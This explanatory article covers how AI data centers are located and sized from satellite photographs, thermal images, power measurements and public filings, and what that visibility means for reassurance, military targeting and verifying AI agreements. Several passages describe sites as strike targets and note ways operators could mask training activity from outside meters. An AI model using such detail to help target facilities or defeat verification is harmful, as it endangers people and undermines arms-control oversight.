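# The visibility of AI data centers: reassurance, target data and the limits of concealment

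## AI data centers as objects of observation and attack

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of the specialized computer chips that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. The biggest are among the largest construction projects in the world. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres, and several American sites can draw as much electricity as a large city. Local governments publish many of the building permits, and satellites photograph the sites, so states that compete over AI can watch each other's progress from orbit. In 2026 data centers also became targets in war, with attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes these attacks as a new front. It is unclear whether being able to watch each other's data centers makes any of the competing states safer.

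Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of the AI industry, counts several buildings as one data center if they are less than about 10 km apart, share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. Such a cluster, with its own cooling and power equipment, is usually called a campus. A frontier campus is large enough to help train the most capable models of its day.

### Why training gathers chips in one place

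A model gains its abilities through training, in which software works through an enormous body of text and other data and slightly adjusts the model's numbers after each portion. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 500 trillion trillion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, the industry's standard unit of comparison, can perform just under 2,000 trillion operations a second at its theoretical peak. At that rate, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand of them, roughly the number that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, would need a month, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at its peak for weeks.

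Because the work is divided among so many chips, they must constantly exchange results. In the usual arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. From that share it computes a gradient, a list of small corrections that would have improved the model's output. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same correction to every copy before moving on to the next batch. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the process as a sequence of barriers that all the copies must reach before any can continue. A model too large for one chip's memory must also be split among the chips in each group, which exchange intermediate results during every step.

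Training slows down when chips have to wait for each other's results. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one more, so a fifth of the training time goes to communication. Distance lengthens the delay. According to *Agora*, conventional training assumes delays of less than ten microseconds between chips and links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 meters in a microsecond, so a delay of five microseconds allows at most a kilometer of cable. Chips that exchange results this quickly have to be in the same building or next door.

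Some exchanges can tolerate more delay, so developers can link separate sites. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) reports that training across several data centers is becoming more common because power supplies and permits limit what a company can build in one place. The pressure to spread out will probably grow. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a frontier training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue, while the largest American power plant generates about 7. But a single site is still simpler, with fewer links to fail and one set of local authorities to satisfy. Even when companies spread a training run over several sites, each campus can be very large.

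Being close to users matters much less when a model is answering their questions. A signal travels from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, whereas a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Companies can therefore put a data center campus almost anywhere that has enough electricity, and they have tended to choose the American South and Midwest over the outskirts of big cities.

### Why the electricity comes out as heat

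Nearly all the electricity used by computing equipment becomes heat, because chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. As current moves charge in and out of billions of transistors, electrical resistance turns the energy into heat. Only a tiny fraction leaves as light through fiber-optic cables. A campus whose computers run at 1,000 megawatts must therefore continuously remove about 1,000 megawatts of heat to keep the chips from overheating.

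AI chips are hard to cool because engineers pack them close together so that they can communicate quickly. A rack of current Nvidia chips, slightly taller than a person and half a square meter in cross-section, draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer halls. Outside, the operator uses either cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates, or air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration units with fans on top.

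The equipment that releases a data center's heat needs open air, so it stands beside the building or on its roof. A campus with twice the computing load needs roughly twice the capacity to shed heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names cooling as a key feature that makes large sites discoverable. The power supply is also conspicuous, because a gigawatt comes through substations and high-voltage lines or from a power plant on the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with proposals for checking compliance, compares these connections with those of aluminum smelters and desalination plants, whose transmission lines are visible even in public satellite imagery.

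### The scale of the largest sites

IT power is the electricity that a site's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Sites with the same IT power can have different computing capacity because chips differ. Analysts express that capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's theoretical peak. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave these estimates for four of the largest sites it tracks. The last column is calculated by division.

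| Site (owner) | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |

Dividing Colossus 2's 946,000 kilowatts by its 1,112,000 H100-equivalents gives about 0.85 kilowatts each. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, uses a rounder figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each.

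The ratio of power to computing capacity varies considerably between sites. New Carlisle ranks first in power but third in computing capacity, probably because Amazon equips its sites with its own Trainium chips. The gap is wider in China, where Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or 2.1 kilowatts each. The campus has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, so an observer who could measure only electricity would badly overestimate how much computing it can do.

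Epoch AI estimates these figures mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the IT power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The figures are also for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the whole facility's maximum power draw. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

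These sizes will soon be out of date. Epoch AI finds that since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028 if construction goes to plan.

Small sites are much less conspicuous than gigawatt campuses, of which there are only a handful. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate, probably an undercount, that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than that.

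### Who watches

Intelligence agencies have the best instruments for observing data centers. Arms control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for satellites and other tools that let one state monitor another without its help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists signs that agencies could look for, including the construction of data centers and power plants in ordinary photographs and the steady temperature of an operating site in infrared images.

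Much of this observation no longer requires a government. Companies such as Vantor and Airbus sell high-resolution satellite images and will photograph a chosen site on request. Epoch AI buys such images and publishes its findings, which covered 96 sites by late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79%.

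Neighbors also watch AI data centers because of pollution. University of Tennessee researchers, in an analysis for *Time* that Ostrovsky cites, found that nitrogen dioxide spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1 site after the company installed gas turbines there. A lawsuit over AI data centers in Mississippi alleges illegal operation and pollution. The US Justice Department responded that national security requires the sites, according to Terrill (2026) in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*. The pollution dispute thus put on public record that the US government considers these particular sites strategically important.

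### Why a rival state would care

The US military has used an AI system called Maven for targeting decisions in its conflict with Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, which predicts that adversaries will target the data centers and networks behind such systems. A commander might want to know where an opponent's computing is located because its forces depend on it, as they do on fuel.

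Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of AI data centers at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which would put New Carlisle at about $39 billion. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observe that data centers are large, expensive and fixed in place, and that an attack on one hurts every organization that relies on it. They worry that a great deal of economic and military value is becoming concentrated in a few such sites.

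The remaining motive is fear of a rival's future AI. Some strategists fear that the first state to build AI far more capable than people at research, planning and weapons design would gain a lead that no rival could reverse. A government that believed this might regard a campus as a threat before it had been used against anyone. Observers can learn very little about a site's purpose from its exterior. It may train new models, serve customers or do both, and Epoch AI often cannot establish which company is using the chips, let alone what for.

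### Reassurance, targets and first strikes

Arms control and deterrence theory supply most of the vocabulary for what follows from being seen.

*Reassurance* is evidence that makes a rival less confident that a threat is being prepared. Suppose a government hears that its rival is secretly doubling the size of a data center campus. If each month's photographs show empty fields where the new halls would have to stand, the government worries less.

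*Target data* is information that helps an attacker find a target, choose it, time a strike or assess the damage. According to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*, leaked Iranian documents describe how Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024 and used it to monitor American bases in the Middle East. The United States later imposed sanctions on the Chinese firm behind the satellite and three other entities, which it accused of supplying imagery that enabled Iranian strikes. China's Foreign Ministry called the reports untrue. The same image can be used for both reassurance and targeting, because a photograph showing that fields are empty also shows the finished halls next to them.

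*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first when tension is high. Two states that keep their nuclear missiles on submarines come close to it, because the victim of a surprise attack could still retaliate. If both kept all their bombers on open airfields, each would have reason to attack before the other did.

A *preventive strike* aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A *preemptive strike* responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians still argue about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Data centers don't launch weapons, so it is hard to say what would count as an imminent threat from one, and an attack meant to stop a rival's AI project would usually be preventive.

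There are three competing views of the consequences of this visibility. The first is that it may reassure governments, because they need not assume the worst if they can count each other's campuses. President Eisenhower hoped for similar reassurance in 1955 when he proposed "Open Skies" flights over American and Soviet territory. The second is that openness gives an enemy a target list, with the size of each site and the date it opens. The third comes from proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence scheme for AI, who hold that exposure to attack is useful because a state will hesitate to race for a decisive lead if its rivals can find and disable its largest projects.

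## What satellite photographs show

Most public estimates of the size of AI data centers start from electro-optical imagery, which satellites make from reflected sunlight and which looks like overhead photography. The detail an analyst can see depends on the resolution, which is the length of ground that one side of a pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places every few days, and anyone can download the images for free, but their ten-meter resolution is too coarse to make out a parked truck. Commercial firms sell images at 30 centimeters, which have more than a thousand pixels for every one of Sentinel-2's.

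The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by the imagery analyst Christina Krawec, puts the price of commercial satellite imagery at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. A recent, sharp image of one site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth has many good images for free, but the viewer can't choose the date. These prices are negligible for a government, but new images of a hundred sites every month would be a significant expense for a small research group.

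### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data halls and warehouses both look like large buildings with flat, pale roofs, but their surroundings usually distinguish them. A warehouse has trucks and loading bays along its edges. To identify a data center, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. The following guide draws mainly on the Federation of American Scientists study, whose patterns come mostly from American sites and are not strict rules.

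| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Usually the largest building, with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm (10 m for the outline) | Warehouses look similar |
| Substation | Open gray lot with metal frames and boxy transformers | 50 cm | Often indoors in China and the Emirates |
| Gas turbines | Neat rows with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Many sites get their power from elsewhere |
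| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles without fans, close to the hall | 50 cm | Look much like shipping containers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks topped with a few large fans | 50 cm | Easy to confuse with other cooling units |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes topped with many small fans | 30 cm or better | Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors |

A substation beside a data center may also serve a factory. Analysts therefore compare satellite photographs with permits, utility announcements and ground photographs before deciding which equipment belongs to the data center.

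### Following the construction

Satellite photographs are most useful during construction, which changes a large area of ground, and free images can capture much of that change. Krawec divides the work into eight stages: clearing the site, planning the data halls, laying foundations, framing in steel, roofing, cladding, installing the cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, when the operator brings the computers into service. Before the roof goes on, an analyst can sometimes tell from the foundations how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

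Krawec tried this on a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna Data Centers is building 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports the claim. Even at ten meters per pixel, the image shows the site's perimeter and a dark line of disturbed earth, which a sharper image from a month later showed to be the start of a road.

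The photographs give less support to Khazna's next claim. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and a large stretch of bare ground at one end. Eighteen days is very little time to finish the foundations and put up the frame. Photographs from late May and June show pale material, probably concrete slabs, still being laid over the foundation layer, and the metal supports were still only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", a possibility acknowledged in the Federation of American Scientists study. Krawec thinks the press release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along than it was.

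Khazna's opening date also slipped. The company first promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025 it had moved the first phase to December 2026, which fits the satellite photographs much better. A foreign government relying on the original announcement would have expected the site to open more than a year too early.

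Photographs can also show that construction has paused. Epoch AI noticed that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin had stopped in January 2025 and concluded that the phase would take longer than planned. Permits are a better guide to what a company intends to build, but an old permit doesn't show whether work is continuing.

Commissioning is the hardest stage to see, since a finished building looks much the same just before and just after its computers start. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the opening of the site's second building to November 2024, eight months after the roof was complete, because the builders appeared to have just finished the cooling towers. Epoch's analysts did not say they were confident until April 2025, after another picture had shown no obvious construction. An opening date estimated this way can easily be wrong by a few months.

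Cooling fans sometimes show more directly that a data center is running. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different instant, so a spinning fan can leave colored smears in the picture. Epoch AI used these smears to conclude that the first building at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia was running by June 2025. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw condensed water vapor above some of that building's cooling towers but none above another hall, where a crane was still standing. It counted the second hall as operational only in May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

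### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating a data center's power and number of chips from satellite images. Its analysts learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, existing databases or social media, and then search images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Krawec doubts that an analyst could reliably find sites without such a lead.

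The analysts then identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. The more heat this equipment can remove, the more electricity the site can use. To estimate how much heat one unit can remove, Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The models' inputs are the unit's type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up.

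One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that three gallons a minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", or 4.396 kilowatts of heat. The permit therefore implies a capacity of 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

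Two formulas lead from cooling to electricity:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computing equipment, and peak PUE is the ratio of their maximum capacities. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information. The cooling overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

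By these formulas, the 210.5 megawatts of cooling at Omaha, divided by an overhead of at most 1.2, should be enough for at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Yet Epoch AI, which also drew on regulatory filings and the likely supply of chips, estimates only 79 megawatts for each building. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips later. The close match with the permit confirms the estimate of cooling capacity, but it is much weaker evidence about the computers inside. At a site like this, cooling capacity is better treated as an upper limit on IT power than as a measurement of it.

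Epoch AI then works out the type and number of chips. When a company has disclosed both, Epoch AI calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs, a method it considers more trustworthy than using the fans. Otherwise, it infers the type from its estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by 1.74 times the power of one chip. The factor of 1.74 allows for the processors, memory, networking and other equipment that go with the chips.

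A single building at Stargate Abilene can serve as an example. Six sources, including direct reports of power capacity and estimates from cooling and chips, put its total facility power at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The rest of the calculation, using the default values, runs as follows:

1. Dividing 147 megawatts by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power.
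2. If the chips are Nvidia B200s, which draw about 1.2 kilowatts each in Nvidia's densest servers, each needs about 2.1 kilowatts with the allowance of 1.74. The building would then hold about 50,000 of them.
3. A B200 has roughly 2.5 times the peak performance of an H100, so the building has the capacity of about 125,000 H100s.
4. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, it cost about $4 billion. Servers and networking account for some $2.7 billion of that, and the building, land and utility works for the rest.

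The cost estimate is the roughest of these results, because Epoch AI uses the same price per gigawatt for every site, regardless of its chips or local wages.

### How far off the estimates can be

The same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. According to Epoch AI, product specifications indicate that a unit's true capacity could be between half and twice what its model predicts. The errors were smaller where Epoch AI could compare the model's predictions with another figure, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the errors at a new site could be larger. Its usual margin, a factor of 1.4, would put the Abilene building's IT power between 75 and 147 megawatts.

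Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes much larger errors. When analysts applied the cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. A smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

Power estimates based on cooling equipment can be checked against other equipment on the site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the campus up to 286 megawatts of IT power for AI. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the research, Epoch AI compared its estimate with the capacity of the substation, 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, 230 megawatts. All three measures are rough, but they are close enough to be more convincing together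 than any one alone. However, they all describe what the site could support, and Huawei may not have filled it. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the capacity of each building by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, which reduces the total from 286 megawatts to about 217. The campus currently has 170 megawatts because one of the four buildings has yet to open.

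Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites, gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts. In the Federation of American Scientists study, Krawec judges this to be in line with the published figure of 300. This is a weak test, because the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. The published figure also covers only what the Memphis utility expected to supply from the grid, and the company had its own gas turbines on the site. Krawec had contributed to Epoch AI's database too, so her favorable verdict on the method is not entirely independent.

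Krawec also estimated the site's grid power from the size of its substations. The utility had marked one on a satellite picture as a future 150-megawatt substation. A later picture shows another of roughly the same size, so she inferred a similar capacity. The utility had announced similar figures, 142 megawatts for the first and 150 for the second. Because she wrote after those announcements, her estimate illustrates the technique but doesn't test it as a prediction would.

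Counting chips has produced a more precise estimate. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* relies on Elon Musk's disclosures of about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips, which it estimates need 278 megawatts, and another 30,000 B200s, which need 62, for a total of 340 megawatts. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to take over all of the site's computing capacity, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips. Estimates from photographs alone had varied more. When the operator removed some chillers and began adding cooling towers in September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate from 340 to 268 megawatts, then restored it in November. The site may have run at a lower capacity that autumn, or the new towers may have started cooling it sooner than the photographs suggested.

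### How much of the world the database covers

The database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity. At the end of November, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. By then its figure for Colossus 2 had risen from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, which put the site in first place, ahead of New Carlisle.

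Epoch AI calculates its coverage by comparing the computing capacity it has found with its estimate of all the AI chips sold. Both numbers are uncertain, so the current share of 46% is rough. Coverage is also uneven. Most of the sites are American, and Epoch AI generally includes only those that will reach about 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold abroad. It also leaves out most facilities that opened before 2024. A government that counted only the sites in the database would miss a large but unknown part of a rival's computing capacity.

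### What a roof conceals

Satellite photographs cannot show which chips are under a finished roof, and a building's computing capacity depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each of the five existing and planned buildings at Google's Omaha site. It estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, has the computing capacity of 40,000 H100s. The fifth, which it expects in 2028, should have about ten times as much, because Google will presumably fill it with much newer chips. If Google replaced the chips in the first building, its computing capacity could multiply, and satellite photographs might not show any change.

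Satellite photographs don't show what software a data center is running. The halls and cooling equipment look the same from above whether the computers are training a model or answering customers' questions, and Epoch AI cautions that a data center may not use all its computers for a single training run. An observer can often establish that a rival has built enough capacity to train a frontier model, but can't tell from the pictures whether the rival is training one.

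Satellite photographs may not reveal even a complete change of user. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using Colossus 1, another leading AI developer's data center, around the start of June 2026. A picture from June 15 shows no major changes since February apart from some solar panels beside the facility. The change is publicly known because the companies announced their deal. Where companies announce nothing, analysts have to guess. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, for example, describes the chips at a campus in Inner Mongolia as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok.

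Satellite photographs reveal less about some buildings than others. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work for it. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as engineers pack more power into each rack. Clouds and smoke can also obscure a site, and in a rainy region many pictures will be useless even if a satellite passes over often enough. Interpreting the pictures takes practice, and newcomers may find it difficult, according to the Federation of American Scientists study.

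In late 2024, before Epoch AI launched its database, the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. They said an analyst would struggle to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from the images. Krawec calls this a conservative view. She agrees that photographs can't show chips or other indoor hardware, but argues that they can verify construction and support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

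Epoch AI's results since then favor Krawec on power, at least for the capacity, rather than the actual consumption, of large sites with visible cooling. Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips have held up better. Epoch AI still has to get the type of chip from company disclosures or infer it from sales and ownership data, so the accuracy of its computing capacity estimates depends on that information.

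## What heat, power use and public filings show

A photograph of a finished data center shows the site's capacity more clearly than how much of it is in use. Heat and electricity use are better evidence of activity, because a running computer draws power and warms its cooling equipment. Permits and grid applications add exact figures, sometimes before anyone has cleared the land. Outsiders can get this information much more easily in some countries than in others.

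### Heat from a running site

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. At everyday temperatures, most of this radiation has a wavelength of around 10 micrometers, about twenty times that of visible light. A thermal camera records this radiation directly, so it works without sunlight. A surface at 37°C radiates only about 14% more than one at 27°C, but that is enough to distinguish a working chiller from one that has cooled to the temperature of its surroundings. Thermal images are more useful at night because the sun also warms idle roofs during the day.

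For decades the thermal images that anyone could download were too coarse to show which parts of a data center were warm. America's Landsat satellites record heat in pixels 100 meters across, so one pixel can cover much of a data hall and the parking lot beside it. The British company SatVu sells much sharper images. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched on March 30, 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. Each pixel still covers about 12 square meters, 136 times as much ground as a pixel in a satellite photograph with 30-centimeter resolution. Even the 5.5-meter fans at Google's Omaha site would span less than two pixels. An analyst could probably tell which group of cooling units was warm, but would need a photograph to know what the units were.

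SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a marketing article from before HotSat-2's launch, claims that thermal images can reveal when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and which of its equipment is under load. Its only example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, presumably taken by the company's first satellite, HotSat-1. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade press article about the same image, attributes each claim about it to the company. SatVu also advertises monitoring that works "regardless of weather", although clouds block thermal infrared much as they block visible light. It mentions up to 20 passes a day, which would need a constellation of satellites that it has yet to build.

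Some evidence from outside the company comes from a nuclear reactor. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which analysts and students studied HotSat-1 images alongside ordinary photographs and other public information. They concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. Reactors and data centers both shed large amounts of heat, so the result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often such a judgment would be right for a half-filled data center. Krawec expects useful signs to be visible at a resolution of 3.5 meters, though she lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

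Estimating a data center's power use from its heat is harder than telling whether it is running. Wind and building materials affect a surface's temperature. Cooling towers are especially hard to assess because they remove most of their heat by evaporating water, so a tower removing tens of megawatts may be only slightly warmer than the air around it. Thermal images are therefore most convincing when they compare two halls of the same design, or the same hall from one month to the next. They can't show what the chips are computing, since a watt of electricity becomes the same amount of heat whatever the software does.

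Anyone can buy a satellite image of a country without that country's permission. Planes and drones get closer and capture far more detail, but *How to Catch a GPU* points out that they need access to the airspace, which a government can refuse.

### What an electricity meter adds

A data center's demand for electricity is high and nearly constant, whereas offices and shops use much more by day than at night. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this flat load as the sign to look for in a utility's records. Many other customers also have flat loads, including refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart from AI data centers because they are also full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts and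 as much as 500 megawatts at a single site. A flat load of 100 megawatts is a good reason to look at a photograph of the site, but it doesn't prove that the site is used for AI.

Several kinds of measurement are possible, and they need very different access.

| Measurement | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meter records | The utility's cooperation, or espionage | Miss electricity generated on the site |
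| Sensor near a transmission line | A person who can place it there | Other customers may share the line |
| Grid frequency recorder | A wall socket on the same grid | Too coarse for one site's everyday load |
| Meter inside the data center | The operator's consent | The operator could tamper with it |

The line sensor measures the magnetic field around a wire, which grows and shrinks with the current. It can track a site's power demand without touching the line, but an agent has to place it near the line and keep it working unnoticed.

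A frequency recorder can detect a large, sudden change in power demand from far away, because the change slightly shifts the frequency of the whole grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to their backup supplies almost simultaneously. The grid lost around 1,500 megawatts of demand, enough for distant recorders to detect. An ordinary change at one campus is much smaller and would be very hard to distinguish from everything else that happens on a continental grid.

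In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how many operations its chips have performed. Economists have used electricity in a similar way to question China's official growth figures. The estimate depends heavily on the chips. Suppose that a site's computers draw a steady 100 megawatts for 30 days. At Colossus 2's ratio of 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the site has about 118,000 H100-equivalents. At their theoretical peak, they would perform about 610 trillion trillion operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. At the ratio for Huawei's Horinger campus, 2.1 kilowatts, the same electricity would yield only about 250 trillion trillion. Real clusters run well below their peak, and an outsider would also have to guess how far below. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse readings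 may catch only large violations of an agreement.

### Telling training from serving

A sufficiently fast power meter might tell training from serving users, which photographs can't.

Because chips in training wait for each other's results, their power use falls and rises together, often within seconds. The biggest swings come when a whole job starts, stops or pauses to save its progress. Meta's engineers saw demand jump by tens of megawatts at such moments while training the Llama 3 models. When a model is serving users, the ups and downs of many unrelated requests mostly cancel out, and total power use tends to follow users' daily schedules. Hourly utility readings would average out the fast swings in training. To detect them, an observer needs readings at least once a second, which usually means a sensor on the site's own power supply.

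Even then, the power trace may mislead. Sudden swings in power use strain generators and the grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them with batteries or by giving waiting chips dummy work. Colossus 1 in Memphis has 150 megawatts of batteries, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. The chamber says they protect against outages and help at times of peak demand, but batteries on that scale could also hide much of these swings from a meter outside the fence. If a campus trains models in one building and serves customers from another, an outside meter measures only their combined power use. Part of modern training also involves having the model write practice answers, which is much the same work for the chips as serving customers.

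*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes that the developer declare what its chips had done. Computers that both sides trusted would check the declarations, partly by repeating some of the work. Power meters inside the data center would then help establish whether the declared work accounted for everything the site had done. This scheme avoids having to recognize training from its power trace alone, but it requires predicting how much power a given piece of work should use. The paper lists that among the unsolved research problems, together with suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for the servers.

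A strongly pulsing trace would therefore be decent evidence of training. A smooth one would be poor evidence that no training was taking place.

### Permits, dockets and grid applications

A company that wants several hundred megawatts of power in the United States has to apply for it, and the process produces documents. An interconnection filing, which is an application to join the grid, typically gives the capacity requested, the general location and the date when the applicant wants power. If the utility needs a new power plant or a special contract to serve the customer, the state regulator may open a docket, a case file that can include demand forecasts and sworn testimony. An air permit application lists the generators and turbines that will burn fuel on the site. City and county approvals add site plans, zoning votes and tax agreements.

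These filings contain details that photographs can't show. The Omaha permit gave the capacity of Google's cooling towers to the gallon, and a grid application can reveal a planned expansion before construction starts. Anyone in the world can read the published filings online, usually for free, and American public records laws let people request many of the others.

Public filings are weakest as evidence of what a company will build. Developers often file the same project with several utilities or request more power than they will need, so adding up the applications exaggerates future demand. Some apply through subsidiaries with obscure names, and utilities may keep a customer's identity or contract terms confidential. A permit states the legal maximum, and the site may use much less. Permits can also come late or never, as happened in Memphis.

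### The Memphis turbines

Colossus 1 began operating in June 2024, before the local grid could supply all the electricity it needed. Its owner, then called xAI, supplied the rest with gas turbines. Michigan Public (2024) reported that city council members heard about the project only the night before it was announced or on the day itself, and that the location at first stayed secret because of "global security concerns".

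The turbines ran without air permits. In a webinar quoted by Willison (2025), a company representative said that temporary sources of pollution could stay in place for up to 364 days without one. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told reporters that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway (Fortune, 2025). DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that the company applied for permits in January 2025, but only for the 15 turbines it intended to keep permanently, so a count based on the application alone would have missed the others.

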